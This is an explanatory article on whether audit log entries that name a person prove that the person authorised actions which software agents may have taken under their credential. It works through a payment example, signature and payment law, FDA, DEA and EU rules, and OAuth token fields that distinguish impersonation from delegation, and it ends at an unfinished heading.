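# Audit logs that name a person: when they prove human authorisation of actions started by software

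## What a name in an audit log records

An audit log is a time-stamped record of actions in a computer system, kept so that someone can later check what happened. Banks keep them for transfers, hospitals for access to patient files, and software companies for changes to code. Most entries name a person or an account, and auditors and managers have long taken the name to show who performed the action.

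An audit log entry may be accurate in every field even though the person it names decided nothing. The people who designed these logs assumed that the person named had acted, but software now does much of the work that people used to do at a keyboard. An agent is software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a user. It can read an invoice, prepare the payment and release it from the user's account, and the log then records the payment under the user's name.

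### One payment, five fields

Take an invented entry from the finance system of a company where Maria Okafor is the finance manager.

| Field | Value | What the field records |
|---|---|---|
| Account | m.okafor | The account whose credential came with the request |
| Action | Release payment to Hartwell Packaging, invoice 20417 | The operation that the system carried out |
| Amount | £18,400.00 | The sum in the payment instruction |
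| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | The moment at which the server processed the request, by its own clock |
| Approved by | Maria Okafor | The name on file for the account that sent the approval |

A credential is the password, key, token or device by which a system recognises an account. In this system, the software fills the "Approved by" field by looking up the name that belongs to the account, so "Maria Okafor" only repeats the information in "m.okafor" and does not prove that she approved the payment. The amount is the sum that left the bank, which may differ from the sum anyone saw on screen. The time stamp does not show when, or whether, Okafor read the invoice.

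A common standard for such entries is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also known as SP 800-53. Under control AU-3, an audit record should establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects involved. The Hartwell entry would need a location, a source and an outcome to comply, but it still wouldn't record what Okafor saw. NIST's notes on the control also accept a process identifier, which labels a running program, alongside a user identifier.

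### From the name to a decision

To get from the name in the entry to the conclusion that Okafor decided to pay Hartwell Packaging £18,400, a reader has to accept a chain of statements:

1. Someone or something used a valid credential for the account m.okafor.
2. Okafor was the one who used it.
3. She was present at 14:32 on 12 November.
4. The system showed her this payment, with this payee and this amount.
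5. She examined it.
6. She decided that it should happen.

The entry records the first statement. The rest is inference.

A name in an audit log used to be fair evidence that the person had authorised the action, because entries were made by hand. To make a payment, someone had to open the payment screen, key in the invoice number and the amount, and press the button. Whoever typed the amount had it in front of them, and a completed form was hard to explain unless a person had filled it in.

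The inference was never certain, because colleagues share passwords and people walk away from unlocked machines. NIST's SP 800-53 addresses this with device locks, which cut off access when a user steps away, and a notice at each logon of the date and time of the last one, so that users can spot a session that was not theirs. Both controls guard against another person using Okafor's account, but they don't address a program to which she gave access herself.

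Software can break the chain in three ways. The simplest is to act under Okafor's credential. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe agents that reach company systems through API keys (fixed credentials that identify one program to another), tokens and service accounts. If Okafor gives an agent a token for her own account, the server receives the same request as if she had clicked, and writes the same entry. This can happen when she is not at work. NIST's text on ending a session makes an exception for processes that a user has set up to continue afterwards, so logging off does not necessarily stop them. Kurtz and Krawiecka also cite an estimate that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. That figure includes all kinds of service accounts, tokens and automated workflows, and does not show how many act under a person's name.

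In a batch approval, by contrast, Okafor is at her desk and using her own password. The software lists 140 payments on one screen, perhaps with only the first twenty visible, above a single button. Her click creates 140 log entries, each with her name in the last field. The entry for Hartwell looks the same as it would if she had spent ten minutes checking the invoice, though she may never have scrolled down to that payment.

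An entry can also name someone because of a rule they agreed earlier. Suppose that in March Okafor told the system to pay any invoice below £20,000 that matches a purchase order, and that in November the software found a match and paid Hartwell. Okafor's decision was legitimate. It was a standing authorisation, which is given in advance for every action within stated limits. But she made it eight months before the time stamp and about a class of payments, whereas the entry reads as a decision about Hartwell at 14:32. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that individually authorised steps can lead to an outcome that nobody approved in any single decision. Ten invoices of £18,400 would each pass under Okafor's limit but would total £184,000.

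### Five ideas in one entry

People discussing entries like this one often confuse several similar-sounding ideas. Authentication is the check that the request came with a valid credential for m.okafor. Attribution links a recorded action to a named person or account, and here the system attributes the payment to Okafor based only on that check.

An access permission is a system's rule that an account may do something, for example that m.okafor may release payments of up to £25,000. Engineers usually call this "authorization", which causes confusion because the rule is only a setting. It was in force on 12 November and also on days when nobody made a payment. Authorisation is a person's decision that a particular action, or a defined class of actions, should happen. SP 800-53 also uses "authorization" for a senior official's decision to let a whole system go into operation. Review is the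 approver's examination of the proposed action, thorough enough to reject it if it is wrong.

Authorisation, access permission and review can occur separately. Okafor may authorise a payment without having access permission, by telling a colleague to pay a £30,000 invoice that her own account cannot release. She may authorise the payment without reviewing it, by pressing the button for Hartwell without opening the invoice. Or she may review it without authorising it, if she reads the invoice carefully in the morning, goes to lunch undecided, and finds at three o'clock that an agent released the payment at 14:32. The log entry would be the same whether she approved the payment without reading the invoice or the agent released it while she was at lunch.

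In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between who may act and who caused an outcome. They find that research on delegation to agents has dealt with permission, while tracing the cause through a chain of user, agent, tool and service remains a largely open problem. They also report that the records of agent systems often omit approvals or represent them poorly.

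### The key and the person

Security researchers worked through much of this problem for digital signatures a quarter of a century ago. *Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000) begins with an older technique, the message authentication code, a checksum that only the holders of a shared secret key can compute. If Bob and Alice share the key and Bob receives a message with a correct code that he did not compute, he knows that it came from Alice. He cannot prove this to a judge, because he could have written "Pay Bob $1,000,000" and computed the code himself.

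A digital signature removes that weakness. Alice signs with a private key only she holds, and Bob and the judge can check her signature but cannot produce one. Cryptographers concluded that Alice could not credibly deny having signed.

Ellison and Schneier object that the signature proves only that Alice's private key signed the message. Alice uses her key through her computer, and malicious code on that computer could sign documents without her knowledge, or steal the key if the key is not in tamper-resistant hardware. Asking her to approve each signature, say with a fingerprint, does not solve the problem, since the code can wait until she approves one message and then sign another in its place. In the payment example, Okafor would see £1,840 and approve it, and the system would record that she approved £18,400.

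McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, reach the same conclusion through a legal argument. A person can always contest a paper signature by arguing that it is forged, or that it is genuine but someone obtained it improperly. The traditional safeguard is a witness who watches the person sign. Checking a digital signature cannot replace the witness, because it happens afterwards and establishes only that a certain key produced the signature. They propose signing with a trusted device, such as the separate PIN pad attached to a cash register.

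A contributor to the mailing-list archive *Misc AADS & X9.59 Discussions* writes that a human signature normally implies that the signer has read, understood and approved the text, whereas a digital signature shows only that the signer has a key. Some systems used the same key to sign random data when a user logged in and to sign documents the user approved, so a user who believed she was logging in could be signing a contract.

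An agent that works under Okafor's credential is there because she or her employer installed it, so the gap between key and person is now part of how the system normally works. Even a log on a perfectly secure machine will have it. In 2000 the software between Alice and her key was an intruder, and a reader could treat the argument as one about infected machines that better security would fix.

### What "non-repudiation" promises

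The property that Ellison and Schneier doubted is called non-repudiation. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012) recounts that some engineers and marketing staff at e-signature vendors used the word in an ambitious sense, to mean that the alleged signer would be unable to deny having signed. Some designers represented the property as a single bit in a signature system's code that could be switched on or off. McCullagh and Caelli found it hard to accept that one bit could prevent such a denial.

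Official definitions of non-repudiation vary in strength. NIST's glossary includes one under which it protects against a person falsely denying an action, and a weaker one under which a digital signature helps to "support a determination" of whether a given entity signed. The technology can deliver only the weaker version.

Control AU-10 of SP 800-53 requires "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" has performed whichever actions the organisation chooses to cover. NIST lists the approval of a procurement request among the examples. The words in brackets mean that the evidence can point to either Okafor or a program running for her. Evidence that satisfies AU-10 for the Hartwell payment would therefore show that one of them released it, without establishing which. NIST last revised the catalogue in August 2025, and AU-10 is not among the listed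 changes.

Two optional additions to the control come closer to showing approval. One keeps the credentials of whoever reviewed or released information, and its notes distinguish human reviewers from automated ones. The other checks, when information passes between security domains, that the reviewer's identity is still bound to it, for instance by a checksum, to prevent changes after review. This check would expose a change from £1,840 to £18,400 made after Okafor had finished, but would not show whether she had read either figure.

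How this should apply to agents is unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out considerations for a possible project on the subject, and NIST (2026) invited comments on the identification, authorization, auditing and non-repudiation of AI agents.

### Responsibility for the account

A serious counterargument is that Okafor took on responsibility for what happens under the account when she accepted it. She chose to connect the agent, she benefits from its work, and she or her employer can cut off its access. The bank and the supplier can see only the account name, not who or what used the account. If account holders could avoid all responsibility by saying that their software acted, nobody could rely on any electronic approval.

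Legislators have accepted this argument in Argentina, where the digital-signature law presumes, unless someone proves otherwise, that a signature belongs to the certificate holder. McCullagh and Caelli oppose shifting the burden of proof in this way. They concede that the law sometimes does so, as in tax cases, where the taxpayer is better placed than the revenue authority to show what happened, but they doubt that the same is true of a signer whose computer may have been compromised. Ellison and Schneier also object that the signer would have to prove a negative. But they consider it reasonably secure for two businesses to list their signing keys in a paper contract and agree to honour the signatures. Companies have long made such agreements about cheque-writing machines, whose signatures are not binding in the United States without a contract.

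The rule is a defensible way to decide who bears a loss, and for many commercial disputes that is enough. It settles who must answer for the payment, but not what happened at 14:32. When a company uses a cheque-writing machine, it can be bound by a cheque that no officer ever looked at, even though everyone involved knows that a machine signed it.

Suppose the company requires a person to approve every payment above £10,000. If Okafor's responsibility for her account counted as her approval, every payment under her name would comply with the rule, including those that an agent released while she was asleep. An auditor who wants to know whether the rule worked therefore needs evidence about the later statements in the chain. Nian and colleagues show that when the format of a record lacks a field that a rule depends on, compliance with that rule cannot be decided from the record, however many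 events the system logs. The Hartwell entry, for example, has no field for who or what pressed the button.

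## Deciding what the log has to prove

The Hartwell entry may fully satisfy one rule and fall well short of another. Whether Okafor read the invoice will rarely matter to a court deciding if her company owes a supplier money, but it may be almost all that matters to an auditor testing the company's £10,000 approval rule. Anyone judging the entry should therefore find out which rule applies before opening the log.

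*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts a procedure for this from the way auditors decide whether to take on an engagement. A claim about an agent is ready for audit once it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao's example is a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email", which leaves open which emails count, over which months, and whether one approval may cover several of them. Zhao rewrites the claim to cover only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. One approval may cover several documents for the same recipient, because the firm's policy allows it.

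The reader also has to work out what the £10,000 rule requires. If the company's policy accepts a click on a list of 140 payments, or the standing instruction that Okafor gave in March, an entry produced in either way complies. If the policy requires her to consider each payment, the same entry may record a breach. A reader who skips this step can easily adopt whatever standard the entries happen to meet. The rule also determines who has the burden of proof, and that party loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

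### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Suppose an agent also placed the order behind invoice 20417, Okafor never saw the order, and the company now wants to cancel it. The order would probably bind the company under American law. The main statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model law for states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

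Section 9 of UETA, enacted by the West Virginia Legislature as *Attribution and effect of electronic record and electronic signature*, makes a record or signature attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". Anyone relying on the signature may show this "in any manner", including by evidence that a security procedure works. Under a second subsection, the signature's effect depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law. A signature can therefore be Okafor's act and still have no legal effect, for instance if someone deceived her about what she was signing.

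The word "act" is broader here than in ordinary speech. In the examples in the drafters' official comment, a purchase order is a person's act if she types her name on it, if an employee with authority types it for her, or if a computer she has programmed to reorder stock issues the order in her name. In the last case, she need not have seen the order or even known that stock was low.

Under section 14 of UETA, two parties' programs may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (Maine Legislature, *Automated transaction*). A program and a person may also form a contract if the person does something she was free to refuse and has reason to know that it will cause the program to complete the deal. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to a record "without review or action by an individual". The drafters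 were thinking of software with fixed instructions, but their comment adds that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that learn and rewrite their own instructions, and leaves it to the courts to read the definition accordingly.

A Maryland statute on contracts for software and data, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Determining attribution*, is more explicit. It attributes to a person whatever was "the act of the person or its electronic agent", and puts the burden of proof on the party who relies on the attribution. A supplier under such a rule has to prove that either Okafor or her software agent placed the order, but not which of them did. An order placed by an intruder's program would not be an act of either.

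The rules for bank transfers between American businesses can bind a customer on even less. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, another model law that the states have enacted, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure and acts in good faith, a payment order takes effect as the customer's own "whether or not authorized". The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither from someone the customer had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source the customer controlled. A company that had given its agent a working credential probably couldn't prove that.

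### Two signatures in California

Okafor may also deny that she or any of her software signed. Two California decisions on section 9 show how much evidence is then needed to prove that she did.

Ernesto Ruiz, a service technician, sued the car dealer Moss Bros. over unpaid overtime and missed breaks. According to *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto*, midpage's summary of the 2014 decision, the company tried to move his claim to private arbitration, relying on an agreement with an electronic signature in his name. Ruiz did not recall signing it. The document showed his full name and a time stamp of 11:47 a.m. on 21 September 2011, much the same information as the Hartwell entry.

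Mary Main, the company's business manager, first declared only that Ruiz had signed. She later added that every employee had to log in with a unique ID and password to review and sign the form. The court held that this was not enough because Main had not explained that only someone using Ruiz's login could have put his name on the document, or that the printed time was the time of signing. Without that explanation, a name and a time stamp could not show that the signature was "the act of" Ruiz.

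In *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2016), the employer persuaded the California Court of Appeal that an electronic signature was the employee's act. Jay Espejo, a doctor, had sued over his dismissal, and the medical group wanted arbitration. Julie Tellez, a systems consultant there, described the signing process. Staff gave each applicant a username and password by telephone, and the system made him choose a new password at the first login before he could continue. He then had to agree to sign electronically, accept or decline the document, and type his name. The system placed whatever he typed on the signature line, with the date, the time and the network address of his connection. Tellez concluded that only someone using Espejo's username and password could have put his name there.

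The two signed documents were much alike, and each employer won or lost on its testimony about how the name got onto the page. The *National Law Review* reads *Ruiz* as requiring a detailed explanation of why nobody but the signatory could have placed the signature. Tellez's evidence did not quite go that far. It traced the signature to Espejo's password, which pointed to Espejo himself only if he had kept the password to himself. If he had connected an agent to his account, the employer could have argued that Espejo or his software signed, but not that he must have typed his name.

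An employer had a similar gap in its evidence in *Garcia v. Stoneledge Furniture LLC* (2024). According to the law firm Proskauer, an employee completed her joining paperwork electronically on her first day and later denied signing an arbitration agreement. The employer lost because its evidence did not show that only she could have placed the signature.

Espejo had two further arguments that matter for approvals by software. He remembered signing his employment contract, time-stamped 3:15 p.m., but not the eight-page arbitration procedure, stamped 3:16. He also said that he made a practice of reading documents before signing them, so he would not have signed the procedure a minute later. The time stamps are telling evidence about whether he read it, but they did not affect the court's finding, because a signature can be a person's act whether or not he has read the document.

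He also suggested that the software had copied his signature from the contract onto the second document. The court rejected this in a footnote because Tellez had described a separate signing step for each document. The signature page alone could not have shown whether he signed the second document separately, because a copied signature would have looked the same.

The court in *Espejo* held that an employer may begin by attaching a copy of the agreement that appears to have the employee's signature. The employer has to prove that the signature is probably genuine only if the employee contests it. Under this rule, a log entry that names a person is therefore enough until somebody disputes it.

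### Authority given before or after the event

The law of agency may also bind a company to someone else's act. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal. The agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act. Apparent authority depends on the outsider's belief. If the company let Okafor confirm orders with Hartwell for years, then withdrew her authority last week without telling anyone, Hartwell may still rely on her confirmation. A principal can also ratify an act by accepting it afterwards, once it knows the material facts. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, which cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

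The evidence for each of these is mostly outside the log. Proof of actual authority may be in a letter of appointment, and proof of apparent authority may be in years of correspondence with Hartwell. If Okafor found the payment the next morning, understood what it was for and let it stand, the company may have ratified it, but a record of what happened at 14:32 would not show this. Ratification would not satisfy the company's own £10,000 rule if that rule requires approval before release.

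### Payments: when the bank's record is not enough

European payment law starts from the opposite position to Article 4A. Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2, 2015), if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and entered in the accounts, and that no technical breakdown affected it. Even then, the bank's record that someone used the customer's card or banking app "shall in itself not necessarily be sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment, or that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank that alleges fraud or gross negligence must provide supporting evidence.

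This provision writes the distinction between authentication and authorisation into statute. Because of the word "necessarily", a court may accept the record as proof on the facts of a particular case, but the bank may not treat it as conclusive. Under Article 64, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, and the consent may cover a series of payments.

The UK has almost the same rule in regulation 75 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017. The bank has to prove that nothing went wrong, whereas English courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly. The bank is better placed to prove this because a customer cannot inspect its servers.

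Okafor's company may not have this protection. PSD2 allows banks and business customers to agree that Article 72 does not apply. The UK rules allow the same, except for consumers, very small businesses and charities. Someone investigating the Hartwell payment should therefore read the company's contract with its bank, which may provide that any instruction sent with a valid credential counts as the company's own.

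Neither text deals specifically with an agent that pays from a customer's account. A customer who told an agent to pay matching invoices would find it hard to deny consent to a payment within those limits. A payment outside them is more difficult, because the customer could say he never consented to it. The bank could answer that he broke his duty to take reasonable steps to keep his security credentials safe, and that he must bear the loss because giving them to the agent was gross negligence.

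### The EU's new payment regulation

A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) and a companion directive will replace PSD2 (PwC Legal, *EU's new payments framework*, 2026). The PSR is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the Parliament's calendar lists the final vote for 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

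Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026), written in April, gave the first half of 2028 as the expected date of application. With the final vote in December, autumn 2028 is now the earliest realistic date. National laws based on PSD2 govern disputed payments until then.

The European Commission's 2023 proposal carried the evidence rule of Article 72 over into Article 55 of the new regulation, and its wording is worth checking in the published version. Under Article 59 of the agreed text, evidence of authorisation does not settle who pays when a consumer is "manipulated by a third party pretending to be" the consumer's own bank. She may have opened the app, typed the amount and confirmed it herself, so that all six statements in the chain from name to decision are true. The bank must still refund her, provided she reports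 the fraud to the bank and the police.

After receiving her notice and the police report, the bank has 15 business days to pay or to explain its refusal in writing. It may refuse only if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence on her part. Before concluding that she was grossly negligent, it must invite her to explain what happened, and it cannot count her silence alone against her. The Portugal Brief notes that the article does not cover a payment to someone posing as a relative or a police officer, which remains authorised under the general rules. The bank's log could be identical in both cases. The cases differ in whom the fraudster pretended to be, and a bank would have to look for that in call records and messages.

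### Signatures reserved to one person

Under some rules, a program's act does not count as the person's own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets requirements for electronic records in the industries it regulates, including drug manufacturing, in Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under section 11.50, a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the "meaning" of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. These details must also appear whenever the record is displayed or printed in readable form.

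The "Approved by" field in the Hartwell entry does not meet this requirement, because it only repeats the account name, whatever she thought she was doing. The FDA's rule is more useful where the system shows the signer the meaning of her signature before she signs. She then knows that she is asserting a review and not merely acknowledging receipt, and an investigator can later test that assertion. If programmers have set every signature to read "review", the field is little evidence of what the signer meant.

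Part 11 also restricts who may use an electronic signature. Each signature must be unique to one individual, and signatures based on passwords must "be used only by their genuine owners". Companies must administer these so that nobody else can use one unless at least two people collaborate. An employee who gives an agent her signing password therefore puts the company in breach, even if she wanted every document signed. Under UETA, those signatures could well be her act.

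Section 11.50 governs the form of the signature but does not require a review. Other FDA rules do. For example, a drug manufacturer's quality control unit must review and approve a batch's production records before the batch is released. An inspector needs evidence that the signature is complete and that the review took place, because a batch record can have a complete signature even if nobody examined it.

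The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) goes further in its rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled substances such as opioids. These allow a member of staff to enter the details of a prescription, but only the practitioner may sign it. Signing takes several steps:

1. The practitioner opens a list of prescriptions for a single patient, showing details such as the drug, strength, quantity and directions.
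2. She marks each prescription that is ready to sign.
3. The screen displays a statement that completing the next step is a legal signature, which only the named practitioner may give.
4. With the prescription details still on the screen, she authenticates with two factors out of three: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a hardware token; and something she is, such as a fingerprint.

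If anyone changes the required details after step 2, the software must make the practitioner review the prescription and mark it as ready again. This guards against the substitution attack that Ellison and Schneier described, but only if the prescribing software is trustworthy. The practitioner must keep the token in her sole possession and must not let anyone else use it to sign. If she lets someone else use it, she risks losing her registration to prescribe.

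Under these rules a named entry is much stronger evidence than the one for Hartwell. An investigator who has confirmed that the software meets the standard, and that the practitioner kept her token, can infer from the entry that she was present and that the right prescription was on the screen. The restriction to one patient also prevents her from signing for 140 people with one click. Both sets of rules closely control the circumstances of the signature, but neither can guarantee that the signer reads what she is signing.

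### Decisions reserved to people

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates how health insurers use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. The professional must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

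A log of denials under doctors' names would be weak evidence of compliance. Doctors at the insurer Cigna, for example, allegedly signed denials in bulk. An insurer would need evidence that the doctor had the recommendation and the patient's history in front of her, and spent long enough on them to have considered them. The prohibition on decisions by software alone covers denials, delays and changes, but not approvals. An entry showing that software alone decided a case may therefore be evidence of a violation if the treatment was refused, but unobjectionable if it was approved.

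In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan is a typical example. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 would not apply to the Hartwell payment, which involves two companies, but would apply to an agent that rejected job applicants under Okafor's name.

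Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and it would offer little protection if one click from an employee took a decision outside it. European data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidelines that organisations cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and the oversight must be more than a token gesture. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract. An employee's name on the lender's final letter would not necessarily change that.

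The UK legislated a test of this kind in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act also relaxes the law by allowing most solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards. In many UK cases, the test therefore determines whether the organisation owes the person those safeguards rather than whether it could automate the decision.

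For either version, an entry with an employee's name only identifies someone to question about the case. To show that her involvement was meaningful, the organisation would need to establish what information she had, whether she could have decided differently, and preferably whether she ever did.

The EU's AI Act separates record-keeping from oversight. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", while Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence that the overseer understood the system or was aware of the bias. Zhao also observes that Article 12 does not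 specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company could comply with it and still be unable to prove that a person approved anything.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though exceptions may apply in policing, border control and asylum. The system's logs must identify the people who verified the match. If an entry names only one person, either the record is incomplete or the rule was broken. Even an entry that names two doesn't show whether they checked separately or the second simply agreed with the first.

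These duties do not apply yet. Under a regulation of July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it is used for. One that only pays suppliers' invoices probably does not, though the company's own rules may still require a person to approve its payments.

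### The standards side by side

One action can fall under several of these rules, and an investigator should test it against each separately. In the table, "named entry" means a log entry, like the one for Hartwell, that gives a person's name, an action and a time.

| Rule | What the evidence must show | Does a named entry suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| UETA, section 9 | The signature was the person's act, which includes the act of a program she set up | Only until she disputes it; then the other party must explain how the signature got there |
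| UETA, section 14 | The parties' programs, or a program and a person, formed a contract | Often, if the program belonged to the party named; nobody need have reviewed the deal |
| Agency law | Actual authority, apparent authority or later ratification | Rarely; the evidence is mostly in instructions, past dealings and later conduct |
| Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | The bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith | No, but the bank does not have to prove that a person approved the payment |
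| PSD2, Article 72, and UK regulation 75 | The payer consented, and the bank's system worked properly | Not necessarily; many business customers can agree to a different rule |
| Payment Services Regulation, Article 59 (not yet law) | For a refund: someone posing as the consumer's bank manipulated her, and she reported it | No; the bank may owe a refund even if she confirmed the payment herself |
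| 21 CFR 11.50 | The signed record states the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature | Only if it also states the meaning; other rules may require proof of review |
| DEA rules on electronic prescriptions | The practitioner personally signed, with the prescription on the screen | Only with evidence that the software met the standard and that she kept control of her token |
| California SB 1120 | A qualified professional reviewed and considered the patient's case before a denial | No |
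| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with the authority and competence to change the decision took a real part in it, or an exception applies | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | There was meaningful human involvement, or the organisation provided the required safeguards | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The system can record events automatically | No; the duty concerns the system's capability. Logs of biometric identification must also name the people who verified a match |
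| EU AI Act, Article 14 (same dates) | People can understand, oversee and override the system | No |
| A company's own approval rule | Whatever the policy in force on that date required | It depends on whether the policy accepts batch approvals and standing authorisations |

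## Finding out whether a person or software started the action

Some of the rules above, such as the DEA's on prescriptions, depend on whether a person or a program took the recorded step. After working out which rule applies, an investigator identifies the initiator, meaning the person or software that started the action.

### Reading the identity fields

Many business systems accept requests under OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without knowing that person's password. An authorization server, the part of the login system that checks users and programs, issues the program an access token. This is a signed, usually short-lived statement of whom a request concerns and what the program may do. The program sends the token with each request, and the service copies some of the names in the token into its log.

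An investigator can work through those names in this order:

1. Find out from the documentation or the developers where each identity field gets its value, and which fields existed on the date of the action.
2. Read the subject, which tokens label "sub", and check that it is a person. In the token format that Bertocci sets out in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, the subject is the application itself when no user is involved.
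3. Look for a second identity, such as a client identifier ("client_id"), an actor ("act") or a field that marks agents.
4. Look up that second identity in the company's register of accounts and applications. It may belong to an agent, an ordinary app or another person.
5. If the entry has only one identity, ask for the token or session record behind it.
6. Classify the initiator as a person, software or undetermined.

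An entry that names only Okafor belongs under "undetermined" until other evidence moves it, because software can produce the same entry.

### Software acting as the user

Impersonation is an arrangement in which software acts under a person's own credential, so the record names only the person. The crudest way to do this is to give the agent Okafor's password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues describe a more orderly way in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard also known as RFC 8693:

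1. Okafor logs in, and the authorization server issues a token about her.
2. The agent sends that token back and asks for a new one that the finance system will accept. It sends no token of its own.
3. The server issues a new token with Okafor as its subject.
4. The agent presents this token with its request to release the payment.

Decoded and simplified, the new token might look like this:

```
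{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "sub": "m.okafor",
  "scope": "payments.release",
  "exp": 1794497400
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the service that may accept the token, the subject, the permitted action and the expiry time, here 15:30 UTC on 12 November 2026 in seconds since the start of 1970. The finance system has only one name to copy, so it writes:

```
2026-11-12T14:32:07Z user=m.okafor action=release_payment
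invoice=20417 amount=18400.00
```

Jones and colleagues write that under impersonation, the program is "indistinguishable" from the user to whoever receives the token. But if the authorization server made the agent identify itself in step 2, the server's records will show which program requested the token, and an investigator should ask for them.

### Software acting for the user

Under delegation, the record names both the person and the software acting for that person. The exchange differs at step 2, where the agent also sends a token that identifies itself. If its policy allows, the server then issues a token with both identities:

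```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "sub": "m.okafor",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "payments.release",
  "auth_time": 1794473700,
  "jti": "7f3c91",
  "exp": 1794497400
}
```

A system that copies both names, along with the token's unique identifier ("jti"), would write:

```
2026-11-12T14:32:07Z user=m.okafor actor=invoice-agent
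token=7f3c91 action=release_payment invoice=20417 amount=18400.00
```

The "client_id" field identifies the program that requested the token, and "act" identifies whoever is now using it on Okafor's behalf. These can differ, such as when a shared gateway requests tokens for several agents. Bertocci's format requires "client_id" in every token, so a system that follows it should have a program's name even where "act" is missing. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) build on this in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an unfinished, non-binding draft of best practice for the internet's main standards body. They put the agent in "client_id" and the user in "sub", and require audit records to include both.

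An "act" field does not always mean that software was involved. In the first example in RFC 8693, an administrator's account acts for a user, as when a helpdesk worker fixes something in a customer's account. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to classify what kind of entity an actor is, and proposes a remedy. Until systems adopt one, the investigator has to look up the actor's name to find out whether it belongs to a person or software.

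The field can also contain a chain of actors. If the invoice agent calls a separate payment tool, and the tool exchanges the token for one of its own, the outer "act" names the tool and a second "act" nested inside it names the agent. The most deeply nested actor is the earliest. A log that copies only the outer name would attribute the release to the payment tool and omit the agent that chose to pay Hartwell.

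A log entry can omit the agent's name even when the token includes it. If the finance system copies only "sub", the second token produces the same line as the first. If the log also records the token's identifier, the investigator can look up the agent's name at the authorization server. The name may never reach an older system, because a gateway may have to swap the agent's token for a simple key that the system accepts. The gateway's log may then be the only one that contains the agent's name.

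### Clues when the log names only the user

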